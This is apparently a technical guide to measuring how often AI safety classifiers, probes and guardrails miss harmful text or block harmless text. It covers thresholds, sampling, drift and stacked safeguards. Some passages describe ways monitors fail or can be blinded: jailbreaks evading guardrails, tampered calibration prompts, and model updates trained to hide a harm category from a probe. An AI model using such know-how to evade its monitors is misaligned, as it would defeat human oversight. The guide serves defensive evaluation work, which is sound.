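Discarding the items on which labellers disagreed can lower the measured miss rate, because classifiers often find those items hard. Suppose a classifier misses 3 of 180 clear harmful items and 7 of 20 disputed ones. Its miss rate is 5% on the full set and 1.7% without the disputed items. The team can report both rates. If it can afford only an automated labeller, the resulting rates need the same kind of correction as a judge's.

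### Setting the threshold on separate data

A team should choose the threshold on one part of the labelled data and measure the error rates on another. If it used the same 100 harmful items for both, it could set the threshold just below their lowest score and report a miss rate of zero. The expected miss rate on a new harmful item from the same population would still be 1 in 101, because the new item is as likely as any of the other 100 to have the lowest score.

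The calibration and test sets should not share templates, incidents or users, or near-copies of the calibration items will turn up in the test set. If the team moves the threshold after seeing the test results, it needs fresh data to measure the error rates at the new threshold.

A properly calibrated threshold can still fail on different harmless text. Alotaibi and Ahmed (August 2026) examined two probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to block 1% of 805 general instructions, then applied the same threshold to other harmless prompts.

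| Harmless prompts | Middle-layer probe blocks | Early-layer probe blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus used to set the threshold | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| JailbreakBench's harmless prompts | 26% | 7% |
| OR-Bench sample | 15% | 1% |

Sampling error can explain the first row, since 1% of 805 is only eight prompts, but it can't explain the 26%. Even with just 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is 18% to 35%.

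The probes' scores evidently depend on more than harm. The early-layer probe had an area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.64 for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and 0.87 for telling two harmless corpora apart. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that this probe largely detects topic. The middle-layer probe was much better at detecting harm, with an area of 0.93, but it also separated the two harmless corpora fairly well, with an area of 0.79.

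Both of the other test sets contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so an ordinary product's traffic may differ less from a vendor's corpus than those sets do. But the vendor's threshold is still not guaranteed to produce the advertised false-alarm rate on that traffic. A team that buys a classifier advertised with a 1% false-alarm rate should check the rate on its own requests before using the classifier, and again when the team launches in a new market or adds a new kind of customer.

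### How much a count of misses can support

Suppose the classifier misses 8 of 200 harmful items in the test, a measured miss rate of 4%. The textbook 95% interval is 4% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 1.3% to 6.7%, but this method works badly for rates near zero. If the classifier misses no items, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true miss rate is certain to be zero.

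The Wilson interval fixes this by asking which true rates are compatible with the result. It includes every rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, using the standard error that the candidate rate itself would imply. For a measured rate p̂ on n items, with z = 1.96, the limits are

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 8 misses in 200, this gives 2.0% to 7.7%.

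The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the true miss rate at which the chance of 8 or fewer misses is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of 8 or more is 2.5%. Here the interval runs from 1.7% to 7.7%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, so they are often wider than necessary. Wilson intervals are usually narrower, and their coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall below it for some true rates. Wilson is a reasonable choice for routine reports, and Clopper–Pearson suits a claim that has to hold up in an audit or contract.

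### When the classifier misses nothing

If the true miss rate is m and the items are independent, the chance of no misses in n items is (1 − m)ⁿ. A high miss rate would make a clean result unlikely. The largest rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time solves (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a classifier misses none of the n harmful items in a test set, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate is approximately 3 ÷ n. With 299 harmful items and no misses, the bound is just under 1%. Getting it below 0.1% takes about 2,995 harmful items with no misses.

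Even a classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the claimed limit, would pass such a test, with no misses in 299 items, only 22% of the time. A single miss raises the number of items needed for a bound below 1% from 299 to 473, so a team that finds one has an incentive to decide that the item was mislabelled. The team should settle the labels and the sample size before running the classifier.

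### Variants of one attack

These calculations assume that the test items are independent. The harmful prompts in a test set often aren't, because people can easily generate hundreds of them by putting different requests into a few templates. If a classifier recognises a template, it will probably catch most of the prompts made from it.

The within-template correlation, ρ, measures how similar the outcomes are. If the overall miss rate is 10% and ρ is 0.3, then after one prompt from a template gets through, the chance that another from the same template does too is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 37%. With m prompts per template, n prompts are worth only

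n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 prompts from 20 templates, m is 50. If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, and the set is worth about 64 independent prompts. Adding more variants hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number, the 20 templates could never be worth more than 20 ÷ 0.3, or about 67.

If the classifier catches all 1,000 harmful prompts, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 0.3% when the prompts are treated as independent. If correlation among prompts from the same template makes the set equivalent to only 64 independent prompts, the bound rises to 4.6%. That figure is also uncertain, because a test without misses gives no information about ρ, the correlation between outcomes within a template. If all prompts from a template had the same outcome, the set would be equivalent to 20 independent prompts, one per template, and the bound would be about 14%.

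When there are some misses, a team can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole templates, computing the miss rate each time and reporting the range covering the middle 95% of the results. The same approach works when several prompts come from one incident or several harmless requests come from one heavy user. Young resampled individual prompts and got intervals of about ±2 to ±2.5 points around the overall accuracies. These intervals are probably too narrow, because public jailbreak collections tend to contain many variations on a few well-known originals.

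### Public prompts and unseen ones

Young's November 2025 study has become a standard example of public test sets making a classifier look more accurate than it is. He ran each of ten openly available guardrail models once on each of 1,445 English prompts. Of the prompts, 1,300 came from public sources, including JailbreakBench, two jailbreak collections and 500 ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new.

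Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%. That figure covers both the public and the new prompts, though it is sometimes mistaken for the score on the public prompts alone. The model's accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, a drop of 57 points. The overall figure is high because nine in ten of the prompts were public.

Accuracy also combines recall with the false-alarm rate, so it depends on the proportion of harmless prompts, which differed greatly between the two groups. Young's totals imply about 500 harmless prompts among the 1,300 public ones but only 10 among the 145 new ones. (The rows of his dataset table add up to 100 more prompts than the stated total, apparently all of them harmless.) A classifier that passed everything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, even though its recall and false-alarm rate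 would be zero in both groups. His published rates are detailed enough to work out the recall in each group to within a few percentage points.

| Guardrail model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
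| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard lost most of its recall on new attacks, and Granite-Guardian-3.3 lost a good deal. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its recall may not have changed. Young's conclusion that every model got substantially worse is therefore too strong, although the models that scored best on public prompts did get much worse.

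He also argues that the size of the drop should be the main criterion for choosing a guardrail, which favours Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. This seems wrong to me as a rule for buyers, since a classifier that catches half of the harmful prompts in both the public and new sets has no drop. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B had about the same recall as the 5B model on the new prompts and much higher recall on the public ones. It also handled 88% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 66% for the 5B model.

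The reason for the drop is unclear. Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained on the public prompts, but Young acknowledges that his data can't prove it. The new prompts also differed in kind from the public ones and used styles of attack that he expected to succeed. A team can separate these explanations by writing new prompts that closely match the public ones in topic and style. Memorisation is the likelier cause if recall falls on those too, while a drop only on unfamiliar styles means the public set was too narrow.

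The study also shows why testers need to decide how to count unusable output. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly flagged 50% of harmful prompts and passed 12.5%, which leaves about 38% with no clear verdict. In 11% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. If a live system blocked prompts without a clear verdict, the miss rate would be 12.5%. If it let them through, the miss rate would be 50%. The test should treat unclear verdicts the same way the product does.

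### Results by harm category and language

An overall miss rate can hide a category in which the classifier barely works. On average, the models in Young's study missed 8% to 24% of the prompts in each JailbreakBench category, about 45% of those in the two public jailbreak collections, and 87% of new prompts with a business setting.

There were only 28 of those business prompts. The model that did best on them caught seven (25%), with a Wilson interval of 13% to 43%. Testing several models on the same 28 prompts doesn't add evidence about the category, for the same reason that testing variants of one template doesn't.

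Young tested only English and cites earlier work in which guardrails did worse in other languages. A team whose users write in several languages needs harmful and harmless items in each. Translating the English set is an easy way to start, but native speakers will write about different things and use slang and euphemisms that a translation won't contain.

Four languages and five harm categories make 20 combinations, and showing a miss rate below 1% in each would take 5,980 harmful items with no misses. If the 20 separate 95% intervals are independent, the chance that at least one doesn't contain the true rate is about 64%. Most teams will do better to report each language across all categories and each category across all languages, and to reserve large samples for the harms where a single miss would be serious.

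### What developers report about their own monitors

OpenAI publishes recall figures for the monitor that screens biology and cybersecurity conversations with its GPT-5.6 models. A fast classifier first picks out conversations on these topics, and a reasoning model then decides whether to block them. The figures below are for the two stages combined.

| Domain | Overall recall | Prompts | Generated responses |
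|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

The test set contains borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations found by the company's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour that hadn't appeared in traffic. Experts in the two fields checked the examples. OpenAI describes the set as deliberately challenging, so the monitor may catch a larger share of blatant misuse than of the misuse in the set. But the real conversations include only misuse that had already been detected.

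The system card doesn't give the number of examples or the false-alarm rate beside these figures. If the cybersecurity set had 200 examples, the interval around 80.6% would run from about 75% to 86%; with 2,000, it would be about 79% to 82%. Without the false-alarm rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether a different threshold would have been better.

The table suggests that when the monitor misses a prompt, it tends to miss the response too. If these misses were independent, only about 5% of cybersecurity examples would go undetected, assuming that every column covers the same examples and that an example counts as caught when the monitor flags either its prompt or its response. The actual figure is 19.4%. Checking prompts as well as responses raised recall by less than one percentage point over checking responses alone.

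OpenAI also states that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The increase could come from better recall, a stricter policy or more false alarms, and OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of legitimate users. The later GPT-6 Astra card describes a monitor test set with the same components.

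Other published figures measure how often classifiers intervene. Anthropic reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that classifier triggers on a benchmark called FrontierBench fell from 42% to 5% with Opus 5. A lower trigger rate helps people with legitimate tasks but doesn't show whether the classifier still catches harmful ones.

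An outside test of OpenAI's biology safeguards comes closer to giving both error rates. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used BioTIER, a test containing harmful requests that a system should refuse and benign ones that it should answer. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the harmful requests and answered 99% of the benign ones, while Astra refused 82.9% and answered 95.3%. From Sol to Astra, the share of harmful requests that got through roughly halved, from 33.8% to 17.1%, while false refusals rose from 1% to 4.7%. These rates cover the model and its safeguards together, and BioTIER counts an evasive answer as a refusal, so they don't measure the monitor's own recall.

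## Estimating misses in live traffic and tracking changes over time

A labelled test set measures recall only on the harmful items it contains. Live traffic contains others, so a team also needs to know how much harmful text its classifier misses in use. Ordinary review can't show this, because reviewers mostly read flagged text and the misses are all in the traffic the classifier passed.

Suppose reviewers confirm that 800 of last month's flagged items were harmful. The classifier's recall was 94% if it missed another 50 harmful items, but only 29% if it missed 2,000, and the review queue would look the same in both cases. When a classifier gets worse, reviewers confirm fewer harmful items, which can look like a drop in misuse over time.

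User complaints reveal some misses, but people who wanted the harmful output have little reason to report it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest runs daily to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. These estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

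Reviewing a random sample of the passed traffic can provide an estimate of misses, but it takes many hours when harm is rare. If 1,000,000 passed items include 200 harmful ones, reviewers will read an average of 5,000 items for each miss they find. A sample of 3,000 has a 55% chance of containing no misses. Finding about 20 would take 100,000 reviews, or nearly 1,700 hours at a minute each.

Large platforms have the same problem. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, sampled content that remained on Facebook after automated removal, where between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 items broke the rules. Although they chose carefully which items to label, they found no violations on many days, so they reported an upper bound on the rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*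 (2026) likewise cautions against treating zero observed failures as a failure rate of zero.

### Reviewing more of the higher-scoring items

Most classifiers also score the items they pass, and an item just below the threshold is more likely to be a miss than one with a much lower score. A team can therefore review a larger share of the higher-scoring items, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards. In the example below, the classifier caught 800 harmful items and passed 1,000,000 items.

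| Passed items | Total | Reviewed | Found harmful | Each reviewed item represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Lower-scoring | 990,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 495 | 0 |

The weight in the fifth column is one divided by the item's chance of selection. The weighted estimate is 200 misses, so the estimated recall is 800 ÷ (800 + 200), or 80%. Without the weights, 20 harmful items in 3,000 reviews would give an estimate of about 6,700 misses.

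The 80% recall estimate is much less certain than it looks. Finding nothing harmful in the 2,000 reviewed items from the lower-scoring group is compatible with a harmful rate of up to about 0.15%, by the zero-miss bound. At that rate, the group's 990,000 items would include nearly 1,500 misses, and recall would be 800 ÷ 2,480, or roughly a third. A single harmful item in the sample would have added 495 estimated misses and cut estimated recall from 80% to 54%.

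Sampling by score doesn't lower this ceiling, but it is good for estimating the misses near the threshold and collecting examples of them. A plain random sample of 3,000 items would have put the ceiling lower, at about 1,000 misses, if it found none, but it would probably have found one at most and given the team little to learn from. To show that the lower-scoring group contains no more than 200 misses, the team would have to review about 15,000 items from that group and find nothing harmful.

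Labelling mistakes matter most in the lower-scoring group. If a labeller wrongly marks one harmless item in 1,000 as harmful, 2,000 reviews will produce about two false misses, which add 990 to the estimated number of misses. A second person should check every apparent miss with a large weight.

### Choosing the sampling weights

A team can also vary the chance of selection smoothly with the score. In its simplest form, the weight that Dobi and colleagues give an item is

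w = C × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of times users saw the item, s is its risk score, γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores, and ε is a small positive number. An item's chance of selection is proportional to w. In a chat product, where each response usually has one reader, C can be 1. The ε matters because an item with no chance of selection can't contribute to the estimate, however harmful it is.

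With γ set to 1, the proportion of violations in Pinterest's samples was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone, depending on the policy. The company keeps the actual rates confidential, so Dobi and colleagues used a simulation to show how γ affects precision. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by another 15%. At a γ of 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because the sample contained very few low-scoring items, each with a very large weight, and the estimate depended on whether one of them was harmful.

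The simulation also tested a score that becomes less informative. The estimates stayed almost unbiased, but the interval widened by up to 63%. This is useful for tracking misses over time, because a worse score makes the estimates less precise without creating a false trend.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two approaches by dividing items into groups and, within each group, sampling the items most likely to be errors more often. On images of handwritten digits, where the model was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave an error estimate about as precise as 900 chosen at random. The gains were smaller on most of the other datasets. On one medical dataset, weighting by score without groups did slightly worse than random sampling because the score predicted errors poorly.

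Those experiments estimated overall error rates, but *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested recall directly. The tool searches a collection of notes for paragraphs about wages, which are rare. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands cut the reported spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

### Using a second detector

Another way to find misses is to run a different detector over the same traffic and have people check what it flags. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a main detector that reads the prompt and a second one that tests whether a suspected jailbreak also gets a model to answer other harmful requests. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the second detector missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the main one, but it was better at finding kinds of attack that weren't in the main detector's training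 data.

If two detectors make their mistakes independently, the overlap between them also gives an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. The share of the second detector's confirmed finds that the first also caught is an estimate of the first detector's recall. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) has a worked example in which a keyword search flagged 49 of 2,000 items, a semantic classifier flagged 56, and both flagged 30. With a small-sample correction, the estimated total is

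(49 + 1)(56 + 1) ÷ (30 + 1) − 1 ≈ 91

Together, the two methods found 75 different items and missed an estimated 16 more. The 95% interval for the total number of items is 78 to 104.

Safety classifiers often learn from similar data and fail on the same things, so assuming independence is risky. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful items, and 300 of them are in a language that neither detector handles. Of the remaining 700, the first detector catches 560, the second catches 420, and both catch 336. Capture–recapture estimates 560 × 420 ÷ 336 = 700 harmful items in total, which leaves out the 300 in the unsupported language. It therefore puts the first detector's recall at 80%, when its true recall is 56%.

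*On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that this kind of positive dependence is often present in public health data and makes the standard estimate too low. A team can at least check how much its result depends on assuming independence. In the keyword example, if the odds that one method catches an item are five times as high when the other has caught it, the estimated total rises from 91 to about 157 and the keyword search's recall falls from 54% to 31%. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) develops intervals that require only a limit on the dependence, but the team still has to justify that limit.

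I think a second detector is more useful for choosing what to review than for estimating the total. The team can review a large share of the items that the classifier passed but the second detector flagged, sample the rest at a lower rate, and weight the results as before. If both detectors miss the same kinds of attacks, the estimate is then less precise but still unbiased.

### When a monitor reports no problems

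Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared an automated monitor with human review of an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of conversations, the monitor caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that reviewers found, or 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations that included the first batch, the monitor's pass/fail gate reported no failures, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The monitor therefore presumably caught the two problems through its log of low scores. They roughly estimate overall recall at 18%, though the batches counted different things.

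They argue that if a gate flags nothing, the team can't bound the true failure rate without independent human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help, because there are no flags to scale up. If the team knew that recall was 20%, zero flags in 100 conversations would put the true rate below about 15%. But the interval for the gate's recall in that batch runs from 0% to 14%, and a gate with zero recall would flag nothing however many failures there were.

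The low recall came mainly from a missing connection between the language model inside the monitor and the gate. In a set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes reached the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The defects were also mostly problems with orders and shopping carts, and a program had generated the conversations to include difficult cases. For these reasons, the 18% is a poor guide to what a safety classifier would miss. Any system could have the same missing connection, though, and a team can check for it by sending known harmful test items through the live system and confirming that each one produces an alert.

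Human reviewers miss defects too. When two people separately read 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. Recall measured against one reviewer therefore covers only the defects that reviewer noticed.

### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

Before launch there is no live traffic to sample, and a failure that never appears in a test of 1,000 requests may still appear among millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from the riskiest requests in a small test.

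Researchers start with p, the probability that a given request gets harmful output on one attempt. When p is too low for the test to show a failure, such as one in a million, they can sometimes calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test to the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. Extending the line gives the highest p to expect among a larger number of requests.

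For example, suppose the line puts the highest p at one in a million for 100 requests and one in 10,000 for 1,000 requests. The exponent of 10 goes from −6 to −4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by two thirds again. The highest p would be about 1 in 460 among 10,000 requests and 1 in 60 among 100,000.

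Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The other 28% must therefore have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

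Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but is less realistic than counting any useful answer. A smaller test sampled responses repeatedly and looked for a key piece of information. In that test, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

The method assumes that the requests in deployment are of the same kind as those in the test, only more numerous. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes how this assumption can fail badly. Suppose one request in 10,000 is of a kind the model handles very badly. A test of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing none of these, and in that case the line is fitted only to the other kinds. A million requests in deployment would include about 100 of the bad ones. The tail may also not follow a straight line.

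*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that harm estimates on 30% of a set of 7,725 requests reliably predicted the risk on the other 70%. But the set consisted of 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each, so the two parts may have contained versions of the same requests, which would make this a weak test of whether forecasts hold for new kinds of request.

Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of request, and they note that attackers may adjust their requests to the model. Their method is therefore best for estimating what happens when usage grows but the kind of request stays the same. They also suggest applying it to live traffic, where a team can update the forecast as new requests arrive.

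### How attacks and model updates change the error rates

Piet and colleagues measured how often a classifier misses attacks when the attacks change and the classifier doesn't. They trained the classifier on one month of data from 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They built the data partly from an archived website where users voted on jailbreaks, so the miss rate may rise at a different speed in a real product's traffic.

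Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This worked because most new attacks resembled old ones. A completely new kind of attack can defeat this method, because the detector labels the attacks it misses as harmless and then trains on those labels.

Error rates can also change while the traffic stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which read a model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, updated the underlying model, and ran the same prompts again without changing the probe or the threshold. They counted a probe as damaged if its false-alarm rate at least doubled or at least halved.

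By that standard, 11 of 18 comparisons showed damage. For four of the 18, the table gives the false-alarm rate after the update divided by the rate before it.

| Update | False-alarm ratio | Recall before → after | Area under the ROC curve before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
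| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 1.03 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |

In the first row, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is an average of many ratios, so it differs slightly from the ratio of those two averages.) In the third row, the probe lost half its recall, but a team that watched only false alarms would have seen an improvement.

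The area under the curve hardly changed in any of the 18 comparisons, because it depends on whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, and they still did after the updates. But the scores had shifted relative to the fixed threshold, which changed the operating point. A check based on the area under the curve, run at many layers of the models, caught about 2% of the damaged cases.

Most of the deterioration occurred in the first set of nine comparisons, where the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight. In the second set, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Most comparisons in the first set were between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, a bigger change than most product updates, while the second set covered new releases and later training steps. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two sets, so the kind of update may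 not explain the difference. All the models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters.

A separate classifier that reads only the user's text wouldn't have this problem, because the update changes neither the text nor the classifier. A classifier that reads the model's responses could still be affected by changes in their wording.

Resetting the threshold takes little compute. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model in the first set and chose a new threshold from their scores, which brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A reset doesn't necessarily restore recall, however. For the Mistral update in the first row, recall was 35% after the reset, below the original 40%. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering, because replacing ten of the 1,000 with high-scoring harmful ones made the reset probe flag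 less than 2% of harmful prompts.

Harmless prompts can't show whether recall has changed, so the team needs labelled harmful prompts as well, ideally for every important category. In another experiment, Shire and Kim trained updates to hide one category of harm from the probe. In three of five attempts on one of the three categories they tried, neither the area under the curve nor an estimate of the false-alarm rate revealed the loss. A small set of labelled harmful prompts that the updates had not directly targeted revealed the loss in all three of those attempts.

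### When to measure again

Regular sampling catches gradual changes only if the samples are large enough. If reviewers find 20 misses among 1,000 higher-scoring items one week and 30 among 1,000 the next, chance could easily explain the difference. A rise to 40 would be hard to explain by chance. Pinterest's system labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy to detect weekly changes of about 5% to 6.5%.

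A sudden rise can also come from the labelling. When an alert fires, Dobi and colleagues label the same items again and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting that the change is real. Some events are good reasons to measure again without waiting for an alert:

- The company updates the model, fine-tunes it, or changes its system prompt or prompt format.
- The classifier gets a new version or a new threshold. Running both versions on the same items separates the effect of the change from a change in traffic.
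- The policy or labelling rule changes. Old items need new labels before a comparison with earlier months makes sense.
- The automated labeller or its instructions change.
- The product reaches a new language, market or type of customer, or gains a feature that changes what people send.
- A complaint, an incident or a second detector reveals a kind of miss that the test set doesn't contain.
- The block rate or the distribution of scores moves without an obvious cause.

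These methods all require somebody to read what users wrote, including much harmless text, and privacy rules may forbid it. Piet and colleagues built their dataset because such restrictions prevented them from testing on AI companies' user traffic. At Pinterest, a language model does most of the labelling without seeing users' identities, and trained staff check a subset. The company also restricts access to the samples and limits how long it keeps them. Chat logs are harder to handle this way because people put names and private details in the messages themselves.

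Privacy limits also change what the estimate covers. If a company can't review conversations from customers whose contracts forbid storage, those conversations can't be sampled, and weighting can't correct for their absence. A recall of 80% on other customers' traffic is not a direct estimate of recall on theirs. The company may still be allowed to record the classifier's scores without the text. If the pattern of scores differs between the two groups, the estimate may not apply to the unreviewed traffic. Similar patterns are only weak evidence that it does, because the most important misses have low scores.

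## Testing several safeguards together against attackers who adapt

A second safeguard adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first, so a team that uses several safeguards needs to measure how much their misses overlap.

### When two safeguards miss the same input

Suppose two safeguards screen the same harmful inputs and have miss rates p₁ and p₂. The share of inputs that both miss is

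p₁p₂ + ρ√( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If both miss 10% of inputs and their misses are independent, ρ is 0 and 1% of inputs get past both. If ρ is 0.5, the share is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The extra safeguard is still useful in that case, since it catches 45% of what the other misses, but a team that simply multiplied the two miss rates would expect less than a fifth of the actual misses.

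Two safeguards can have a low correlation (ρ) between their misses even when one adds no protection, because ρ can't reach 1 when their miss rates differ. With miss rates of 1% and 20%, the highest possible ρ is about 0.2. At that value, the weaker safeguard misses every attack that the stronger one misses, so adding it catches no more attacks.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often several safeguards missed the same action. The safeguards screen an AI agent's actions, such as running a command, before the agent carries them out. One safeguard was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as classifiers. The test contained 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked.

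The rules missed 13.4% of these actions and one of the language models missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. When two language models each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence. That implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. Choosing language models from different companies made little difference.

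The result for the rules is less certain than it looks, because it rests on only seven joint misses. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the language models but couldn't establish that they were independent. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in a set about cloud systems, which the rules weren't written for. Nobody in the study tried to get around the rules, though an attacker who knew them could do so easily.

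A safeguard's own miss rate doesn't reliably predict how much it adds to other safeguards. When Yang added rules for cloud systems to the rule set, the set's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the extra rules caught nothing that had got past any combination of three language models. Miss rates also depend on how referrals are counted. One language model's miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. A team should count referrals as catches only if somebody will review them before the action goes ahead.

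### Three different measurements

The formula requires both safeguards to see the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that an attacker who adapts will use a different prompt against each safeguard, so attacking the safeguards separately doesn't supply the ρ in the formula. They distinguish three quantities that a team might measure:

- **Shared vulnerable requests.** For a given harmful request, can the attacker find a prompt that gets past safeguard A and a prompt, possibly a different one, that gets past safeguard B?
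- **Shared missed prompts.** Does the same prompt get past both A and B? The formula describes this quantity.
- **Success against the assembled system.** How often does the attacker succeed when all the safeguards are running together?

Testing safeguards separately and testing them together can give completely different answers. Suppose that for each of 100 requests, an attacker finds one prompt that gets past safeguard A and another that gets past safeguard B, but A blocks every prompt that works on B, and B blocks every prompt that works on A. Each safeguard alone fails on all 100 requests, yet no prompt in the test gets past both. If the attacker then works on the combined system, new prompts might get past both safeguards for all of the requests or for none of them, and you can't tell which from the earlier results.

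Safeguards can also affect each other. If one changes the prompt or the model's instructions, the next one receives input that its own test didn't include.

### Seven safeguards around two older models

Alotaibi and Ahmed added seven safeguards to Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B and tested them with JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. The safeguards were a guard model, two probes, two filters for unusual text, a system prompt that encouraged refusals, and a method that compared the model's responses to several altered copies of the prompt. They ran two families of automated attack three times each, with different random seeds.

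On Vicuna, requests that got past one safeguard often got past another too. Among the fifteen pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations don't show that the safeguards share a weakness, because two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. No pair exceeded that by more than 0.026, and the three estimates behind the 0.62 ranged from 0.56 to 0.66.

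Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded without safeguards removed 71% of the average correlation. The safeguards were still far from independent, but the experiment provides no evidence that any particular pairing was responsible. The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less, mainly because the guard model blocked nearly everything and left few failures to compare.

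To measure how often different safeguards miss the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 attack prompts through each safeguard. One text filter and one probe blocked none of them, so both systems returned the unprotected model's responses. Their results therefore had a correlation of 1.0, which could be mistaken for a sign of identical weaknesses. Running the same prompts through the unprotected model makes it easy to spot safeguards that block nothing.

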